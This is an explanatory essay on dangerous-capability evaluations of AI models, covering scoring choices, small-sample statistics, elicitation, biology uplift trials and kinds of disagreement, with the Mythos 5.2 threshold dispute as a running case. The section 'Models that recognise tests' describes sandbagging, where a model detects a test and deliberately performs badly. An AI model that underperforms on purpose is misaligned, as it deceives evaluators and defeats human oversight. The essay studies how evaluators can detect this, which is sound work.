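# Factual uncertainty and interpretive disagreement in dangerous-capability evaluations

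## How does a test result become a verdict on danger?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or automating the research that produces more capable AI. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually runs these tests before release and uses them to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Outside auditors, who test the model or review the developer's evidence and argument, sometimes look at the same results. Two competent parties can read the same results and disagree about whether the model is acceptable.

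In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not reached the threshold in the company's safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of Anthropic's own AI research and development. The commentator thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28 and 32 of 100 refits at 2 or above. Given these figures, thezvi argued, nobody could confidently say the speed-up was below 2, so Anthropic had to treat the threshold as reached. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed a day after the release, in a filing for its share listing, that it did count the threshold as met, but because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. The disclosure did not settle the dispute over Mythos 5.2.

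### What the tests are and who runs them

These tests measure what a model can do. Whether it tends to do harm is a separate question, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of that tendency. A model can have a dangerous capability without a tendency to do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous even though it disobeys no one.

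The cheapest kind of test is the question set, or benchmark, which has fixed questions and a standard way of marking, so testers can run it again on the next model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that might interest a malicious actor. In agent tasks, which are more demanding, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself, for example to find and exploit a weakness in a practice network.

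Human uplift trials measure how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. In the design that Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes, one group gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups' results is the measured uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they come closer than tests of the model alone to showing whether it would help someone cause harm.

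Developers also survey experts, often their own staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based the judgement about research automation in its February 2026 risk report mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

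METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do autonomously, is one of a small number of outside evaluators. Developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Outside evaluators often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

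### From record to decision

Every kind of test leads to a verdict through the same five steps. Suppose a developer gives a model 200 published laboratory protocols, each with an error testers inserted, and asks it to pick the error from four options.

1. **Record.** The logs show that the model picked the right option 160 times, picked a wrong one 25 times and declined to answer 15 times.
2. **Score.** The model got 80 percent.
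3. **Claim about capability.** The model can help a person work out why an experiment failed.
4. **Claim about risk.** A novice with access to the model would be appreciably more likely to succeed in producing a dangerous pathogen.
5. **Decision.** The developer will release the model only with stronger safeguards.

Only the record is an observation. Everything below it needs something that nobody can find in the logs.

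Even the score depends on choices the testers make. The 80 percent counts the 15 refusals as failures. If the testers exclude them, reasoning that a refusal shows nothing about ability, the score is 160 out of 185, or about 86 percent. Testers have to choose a scoring rule, which determines whether what a model did counts as a success, a failure or an excluded run. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to check whether a low score reflects limited capability or something else, such as refusals or deliberate underperformance by the model. Testers also have to choose what to count. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separate the criterion (here, noticing what is wrong with a protocol) from the metric that stands in for it (the share of correct picks). They warn that evaluators who treat the two as the same can no longer ask whether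 the metric was a good one.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because treating it as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates how much the form of a test matters with a geography question. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos can pick it out when given London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane to choose from, though both versions test knowledge of geography. Batalis makes the same point about laboratory protocols. A model that can identify errors testers have added to a protocol may or may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed.

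Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to an old puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", a term that covers green emeralds examined before some future date and blue ones first examined after it, so the observations are no evidence for one hypothesis over the other. In the same way, 160 correct picks fit "the model can troubleshoot experiments", "the model can spot errors of the kind testers insert", and "the model can choose well among four options". All three descriptions predict the same answers on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model will help the next user with a failed experiment. Another 200 questions of the same design might not show which description is right. Batalis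 explicitly says that an evaluation can still be well designed and informative when it supports only a narrow claim, as most laboratory experiments do.

A low score raises a different worry, that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For tests of a model's upper limit, the Forum's *Issue Brief* has testers use every available means, including further training, on the model before the developer adds safeguards. But it ties this effort to a specific threat, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than to an adversary with unlimited resources. So the right amount of elicitation depends on which threat the testers are considering. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do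 it with that much elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

The next step is from capability to risk, which depends on more than the model. CSIS describes this step in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what that actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money and materials, and a model adds rungs. The same rung may be worthless to a novice without a laboratory and decisive for a technician with one. Judging whether a model that "can troubleshoot" is dangerous therefore requires a threat model, an account of who would do what to cause the harm and what currently stops them.

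CSIS reports two results that can lead to different verdicts on danger. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 percent with the model.) In a trial where 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, with models from mid-2025, the researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the several stages. People who accept both results can still disagree about what novices lack. Someone who thinks they mainly lack a good written plan will find the protocol study alarming, while someone who thinks they mainly lack laboratory skill will give more weight to the trial.

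Safeguards also make it harder to infer danger from a test result. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring models on dangerous capabilities, treats a knowledge score alone as an overstatement of risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to give them. A refusal rate alone can understate risk, because a model that refuses most questions may still give usable content on the few it answers. Developers do not always explain how they get from such scores to a verdict. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results that often look strong, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

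Many developers rely on a capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum summarises a typical threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer who sets such a threshold makes much of the risk judgement in advance, so that a claim about capability can later trigger the decision directly. But someone must still judge what counts as helping "significantly". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that thresholds tend to merge: risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria for what is acceptable. Two people could agree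 that releasing a model adds a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release it.

### Where a disagreement can enter

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the core assumptions behind evaluations, including that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the test task is a valid proxy for the real task, and that elicitation was adequate. They argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Someone who rejects one of them can accept all the test results and still disagree with the verdict on danger.

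It is also possible to accept every step taken singly and still refuse the verdict. Reynolds writes this as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, "Warr" means that an inference has enough support for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that runs C₁ and then C₂. Support for each does not guarantee support for the combination. Say that one study shows the model finding inserted errors in protocols, and another shows novices succeeding more often when an expert helps them troubleshoot. It is tempting to conclude that the model would help novices succeed. But "troubleshooting" means picking from four options in one study and a conversation about a failed experiment in the other, and the helper has changed from a model to a human expert. Reynolds would have evaluators check, at every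 such join, whether the object, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period still match.

The Mythos 5.2 dispute includes a step of this kind. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but that estimate was for a different internal model. thezvi applied it to Mythos 5.2, reasoning that the two models are reasonably close in capabilities. That may well be right, but it is an extra premise.

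An outside review can raise objections at several steps at once. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one, an error in turning the record into a score. METR also thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, so the results provided little evidence about capability or overall risk. It further objected that Anthropic, in its argument about risk, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. A reader who compared only the two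 conclusions would have missed that METR and Anthropic disagreed about most of the steps leading to them.

Disagreements along this path have two sources. Factual uncertainty means not knowing which of several well-defined states of the world holds, so further evidence could in principle settle the matter. Interpretive disagreement is a difference over what results mean or justify. It comes from different definitions, frames (choices of what the question is and which evidence is relevant) or values, and it can persist even when people agree on every observation. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 seems to involve both. How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is a factual question, and better data could narrow the interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Whether an interval that includes 2 should trigger the threshold depends on how one reads the policy, and better data would help there only by moving the whole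 interval to one side of 2.

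## What can be unknown about a model's capabilities?

Two parties who agree on every definition can still lack the facts they need to reach a verdict, and different missing facts require different evidence. For example, running a test ten thousand times will produce a very precise score, but it won't show whether the testers prompted the model well or whether the task resembles anything an attacker would do.

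### Chance in small samples

Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it fails every time. Its success rate could be zero. It could also be 5%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

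$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is almost 14%. At that rate, someone using the model would more likely than not succeed within five attempts. More attempts lower the bound slowly, and getting it below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the 20 attempts are five tries at each of four tasks, and tries at the same task always come out the same way, the testers have only four independent observations and the upper bound is 53%. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint from the research lab of the company APIsec, gives the standard correction for attempts that are only partly correlated, which is to divide the number of attempts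 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

An upper bound shows which rates remain plausible, but working out how much a clean result should change someone's mind requires the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither hypothesis. After seeing the result, a person's odds on the first hypothesis over the second should equal their prior odds (the odds they gave beforehand) multiplied by the ratio.

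Kaur applies this to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. One hypothesis is that the model produces such output at an elevated rate p_u, the other that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The formula also applies to failed attempts at a task, which are weaker evidence when the success rates being compared are lower. If the success rate is either 10% or 5%, the ratio for the 20 failed break-ins is 0.34, and someone who started at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 25%. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio is 0.90, and the same person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 47%.

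Kaur works out how many clean trials it takes to shift belief by a given amount when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Elevated rate | Clean trials needed to halve its odds | Clean trials needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark result cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any biological or chemical harm is that rare, because the real rates are contested and largely unmeasured. How large a shift in the odds is enough also depends on which error one fears more.

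Kaur intends the argument partly as a defence of benchmarks. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result cuts the odds of the elevated rate almost fourteenfold, and Kaur points out that this is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. The comparison is easy to misread, because a single harmful output would also favour the lower rate. About five would be expected at the elevated rate and two or three at the lower one. If the question is instead whether the model can produce the output at all, one success that testers can reproduce comes close to settling it, while a clean result provides almost no evidence when the output is rare.

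The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the rates are assumed, not measured. The paper's extension to skilled testing may be more useful. It replaces p_u and p_s with the probabilities that a whole testing campaign would bring out the capability in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it reduces those odds by only a third. Even a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the result of the last. To learn the first probability, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

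### Weak elicitation

When a model fails a test that has no positive control, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a test of whether models can exploit a common kind of memory flaw in software. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the flaws. When a project called Naptime ran the same model with better supporting software, the model exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

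A model's score can also depend heavily on who runs the test. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. That difference is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and the next model, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and some of the difference may come from the set-up rather than from effort. Sonnet 3.6 has long been superseded, and these scores are no guide to current models.

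Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and write r(u) for the sensitivity of the available tests at level u. If the model's true level is y_t, the probability that the tests detect nothing above some lower level y is

$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the tests' sensitivity across the gap between y and the true level. If the integral is 2, the tests miss everything in that gap about 14% of the time. Halving the sensitivity raises this to 37%. Danger does not really fit on one scale, and nobody has measured r(u) for actual tests, so the formula can't be used to correct the result of any particular evaluation. But it explains why the highest level testers detect will fall further behind the true level when models improve faster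 than testers build harder tests.

The obvious remedy is more effort from a different team. If scores keep rising as testers add tools, attempts or further training, they haven't yet found the model's limit. The case for a real limit is stronger when several teams using different methods stop at about the same level. Barnett and Thiergart object that there is no principled way to know when elicitation is optimal, but they note that for misuse, testers need only do better than the attackers they are worried about. That is possible in principle when testers can retrain the model and attackers can't, though theft of the model would remove this advantage. They think current evaluations fall short even of this lower standard. Testers may also have too little time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which left it little room to try a second approach if the first one failed.

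### From the test to the laboratory

Two studies of biology novices, using overlapping sets of models from mid-2025, show how uncertain it can be whether a test result carries over to the real world.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that experts also attempted. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full capabilities.

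The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports the hands-on laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

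The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing the three central tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

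| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks (main outcome) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| "Typical" task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks. Hong and colleagues added it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. It estimates an 85.5% probability that models help on a typical task. (Its interval happens to have the same upper limit as the main outcome's, but the two intervals measure different things.) Other results also favored the group with models. In cell culture, that group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Across the four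 tasks after pipetting, a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

### Two accurate readings of one trial

The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome, where participants with models did slightly worse than those without. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to models would occur about 76% of the time. No individual task showed a significant difference among all participants either. Cell culture did so only among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

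The trial also did not exclude substantial uplift. The interval for the main outcome extends to a completion rate 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%. The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

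So the lack of significance does not establish a lack of uplift. To support a claim of no uplift, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first state the smallest effect that would worry them and then check whether the data rule out anything that large. They also recommend a sample big enough to give a 95% chance of detecting such an effect if it exists. In their example, the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold increase in performance. By that standard the trial by Hong and colleagues is reassuring, since both the main interval and the pooled one end well below 5. But neither interval rules out a doubling, so the trial is not reassuring if an effect of that size would be worrying. The choice of threshold is a judgement about risk, and trial data cannot determine it.

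A larger trial could settle whether the rate doubled. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, assuming a one-sided test with 90% power, as the planners did. Hong and colleagues also suggest giving participants more time, which might raise completion rates and provide more information per participant.

The trial may not resemble a real attempt, and adding participants would not settle whether it does. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and the researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified the cloning, so the trial may overstate what novices could do on their own. It may also understate how much models can help, because participants had only four hours of training in using them and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. For these reasons, and because models keep improving, Hong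 and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Their records offer some clues about why novices gained a lot at a computer but little at the bench. For molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work, and that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect on cell culture, but nearly all their participants were novices, so the trial could hardly have detected such a difference.

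Checking the stand-in task would reduce this uncertainty more directly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers measure how similar tasks are, and show that results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before extending any conclusion to a dangerous one. As a possible minimum, they suggest that the safe task should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. That is a modest requirement, and going from the safe tasks to the dangerous one would still be an extrapolation because nobody can ethically run the dangerous task to check.

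### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model will try to do the tasks it can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might instead recognise that testers are checking it for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A related worry is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, without trying to hide what it can do.

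Repeating a test helps little when the same cause can produce every failure. Suppose a model with the capability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it would never pass. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and three independent failures have a ratio of 0.001, which is close to conclusive. But if there is also a 20% chance that a capable model would recognize the test and deliberately fail every time, the ratio for three failures is just over 0.2. No number of further failures would bring it below 0.2, so someone who began at even odds could never get below a probability of about 17% that the model has the capability.

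The numbers are invented, but the limit follows from the structure of the example. Kaur uses information theory to make the general point that if a model affects the results only through one decision about how to behave under test, the results together can't carry more information about the model than that decision does. Positive controls also lose some of their value, because a test may work reliably on a reference model that doesn't try to hide anything and then fail on the model being tested.

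Evidence about the model's behaviour under test could lower the 20%. Testers can give it the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare the scores. They can also train it briefly on examples of the task. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that training may work where people can supply the examples, as with known software vulnerabilities, but point out that it can't work for kinds of attack that no human has yet discovered, since nobody has examples to train on.

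### Results that readers cannot see

Sometimes the evidence exists but the person judging a model's capabilities doesn't have it. An outsider may be unsure of a model's success rate when the developer is not, only because the developer published a percentage without the number of attempts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found just one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to tell how far the trials depended on one another.

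The one result with exact counts still omits the number of harmful responses. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response is more relevant to what users receive. If a single harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Outsiders cannot settle the number by debating which figure is more likely, but Anthropic could settle it by publishing the count.

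Developers have a reason to withhold some details, since a full account of an uplift study can reveal dangerous methods. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in repositories with controlled access, where legitimate auditors could read them. They could learn how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had and how the test performed on a positive control, even if the public could not.

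## How does disagreement about meaning differ from missing knowledge?

Anthropic could settle how many harmful responses Claude 2 gave in its 2023 test by publishing the number, but people could still disagree about how much uplift is too much, whatever number Anthropic published.

Disagreement that comes from missing knowledge would end if both sides knew all the relevant facts about the model, the people who might use it and the harm they might do, while interpretive disagreement would continue. This rough test excludes facts about what words mean, and moral facts if there are any, because including them would make almost every dispute count as factual. It also assumes that both sides reason well, since a stubborn person can go on disagreeing about anything.

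Whether a disagreement about meaning affects the conclusion can depend on the facts. Suppose one person calls models dangerous if access to them at least doubles novices' success rate, and another only if it multiplies that rate by at least 5. If they learned that access multiplied the rate by 1.2, they would agree that the models were safe, and if they learned that the factor was 6, they would agree that the models were dangerous. If it was 3, they would still disagree, even with nothing left to find out.

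An exact definition therefore has to cover the different ways the facts might turn out. Write w for one complete description of the facts, and V_A(w) and V_B(w) for the verdicts that two people would give if they knew w was true. They have an interpretive disagreement if

$$V_A(w) \neq V_B(w) \quad \text{for at least one } w \text{ that the evidence has not ruled out}$$

The laboratory trial with 153 novices left a doubling plausible but not a fivefold increase, so for now the first person refuses to call the models safe and the second is satisfied. They disagree because they have different standards, and the disagreement continues because there is too little data. A larger trial could end it by showing that r is below 2, even though both would keep their standards.

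People can differ in this way over words, over frames or over values.

### Disputes over words

People sometimes agree about what happened and differ only about how to describe it. Chalmers introduces such disputes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with a story from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. James answered that whether the man has gone round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. The man has been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he has never been behind it. Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and this alone explains why they disagree about the sentence.

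Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people disagreeing as well as the sentence. Two people could disagree about "the man went round the squirrel" for an entirely factual reason if one of them thought the animal was a mouse.

A developer's scientist might say that a model "can troubleshoot experiments" because it usually finds the errors that testers have inserted into protocols. An auditor might deny this because he takes troubleshooting to mean working out with a user why a real experiment failed. If both accept that the model can do the first task but not the second, their dispute is verbal. If the scientist also expects the model to do well with real failures and the auditor doesn't, the dispute is what Chalmers calls partly verbal. Clarifying the word would then leave them with a factual question that they could test.

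Different meanings can also hide a disagreement. Two people might both sign a statement that models gave novices "no significant uplift". One might mean that the trial found no statistically significant difference, and the other that any uplift is too small to worry about. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It may be the more troublesome case in a review, because nobody has a reason to ask what the other person meant.

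Calling a dispute merely verbal implies that the parties should declare it over, according to *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020). That is often good advice, but Chalmers makes an exception for laws, contracts and promises, where something important can depend on what a word covers. A capability threshold resembles a promise. If a developer has committed to adding safeguards once a model can "significantly help" a novice, whether it must add them depends on what "significantly" means. The parties could agree on everything the model can do and still have a good reason to argue about the word.

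### Disputes over frames

People can also understand each other's words and still want to answer different questions. The laboratory trial found no significant difference between models and the internet in how much they help novices. Someone asking whether novices can do this work at all might still worry that nine of the 153 completed all three central tasks, whether or not they had a model. The trial offers almost no evidence about how much a trained technician would gain. Two people could agree on all of this and disagree about which question should decide whether to release a model.

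Stirling (2010), writing about scientific advice to governments in *Keep it complex*, lists questions that regulators might be asking, including "is this safe?", "is this tolerable?" and "is this worse than what we have now?". He uses "ambiguity" for disagreement among experts about how to frame the options, contexts, benefits or harms. Renn (2018), in *Inclusive Resilience*, similarly distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty, which he defines as the inability to quantify accurately and precisely how a cause relates to an effect. Ambiguity, for Renn, is the existence of several legitimate interpretations of the same observations, or of several views about whether they imply that a risk is tolerable. Because the interpretations must be legitimate, a disagreement caused by someone misreading a table does not count as ambiguity.

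In the subtitle of *Toward a Relational Concept of Uncertainty*, researchers who study water and other natural resources distinguish "knowing too little" from "knowing too differently". Brugnach, De Wulf and colleagues write in *More is not always better* that people facing several valid ways of framing a problem may not know which problem to solve or who should take part in solving it. For example, an engineer may think a flooded town needs a higher dyke, while a planner thinks its houses are in the wrong place. Better measurements of the river would help either of them with their own problem, but wouldn't show them which problem to work on.

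Stirling looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave narrow ranges of uncertainty or none. Their results differed by orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This is good evidence that a single study can make a question look more settled than it is. It is weaker evidence that the results differed because the studies framed the question differently, since the studies may also have used different data or contained mistakes.

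Decision theorists usually use "ambiguity" in a different sense, to mean unknown probabilities. If a bag holds 100 red and black balls and nobody has said how many are red, they would call a bet on drawing red ambiguous. Johansen and Rausand, in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), quote the economist Daniel Ellsberg's definition, which concerns the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information behind an estimate. Counting the balls would remove this sort of ambiguity, so it belongs with factual uncertainty. Stirling's ambiguity would remain after the count if people disagreed about whether the bag was the right thing to study.

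Stirling follows the economist Frank Knight, who used "uncertainty" only for cases that nobody can measure and called the measurable ones "risk". Factual uncertainty, as used here, includes both.

### Disputes over values

Suppose a new model finds software flaws equally well for anyone who uses it. Large companies can fix their flaws within days, while small hospitals take months. Two people agree that the model would prevent 100 serious attacks on companies and cause 20 on hospitals, and that each attack would do equal damage. One favours release because it would mean 80 fewer attacks. The other opposes it because it would move harm onto people who can't protect themselves. They use the same words and are answering the same question, but they disagree about how much the distribution of harm should count.

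The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude, as opposed to one in belief. According to a summary of his argument from Oxford University Press, most ethical disputes involve both. Scientific methods can normally settle the disagreement in belief, and this sometimes changes people's attitudes too. The opponent of release might accept the model after learning that the hospitals would get automatic repairs. But the dispute can continue even when people agree on every fact, because they may still want different things.

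Stevenson also held that attitudes determine which beliefs matter to a dispute. Someone who would refuse any increase in attacks on hospitals doesn't need a better estimate of the attacks on companies, while someone who wants to minimise the total needs both figures. When one side dismisses the other's evidence as irrelevant, it may still accept that the evidence is accurate.

The boundary between frames and values is blurry. The International Risk Governance Council, which advises on managing risks, distinguishes different interpretations of the same results from different views about whether a risk is tolerable. Johansen and Rausand object that each can cause the other, and that it is hard to say where one stops. They divide ambiguity into linguistic, contextual and normative, which correspond roughly to words, frames and values, but they treat the normative kind as a special variant of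 the contextual. Leaving the hospitals out of an assessment is a choice of frame, and someone may make it because of their values. Separating the two is still useful, because people who agree to include the hospitals can disagree about how much weight to give them.

A further question is how values should affect the amount of evidence needed before anyone acts. Philosophers discuss this as inductive risk.

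### The same evidence with different priors

Two people can agree on the words, the question and the values, see the same evidence, and still give different probabilities for a well-defined claim. They may have had different priors, the probabilities they gave the claim before seeing the evidence.

Suppose the claim is that a particular model would enable most novices to complete a certain dangerous laboratory procedure within eight weeks. A developer's scientist gives this a probability of 1%, because most novices have failed at similar work even with good written instructions. An auditor gives it 30%, because the model can answer questions as they come up. The model then passes a test that it would have a 50% chance of passing if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 5, and both of them accept that figure. Multiplying their prior odds by 5 gives

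$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 5 = \frac{5}{99} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{5}{104} \approx 4.8\%$$

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 5 = \frac{15}{7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{15}{22} \approx 68\%$$

The scientist still thinks the claim is very probably false, while the auditor now thinks it is probably true. Both have calculated correctly and taken the test into account. If the model passes more independent, equally informative tests, their probabilities for the claim change as follows.

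| Tests passed | Scientist | Auditor | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 68.2% | 63 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 91.5% | 71 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 98.2% | 42 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 99.6% | 13 |

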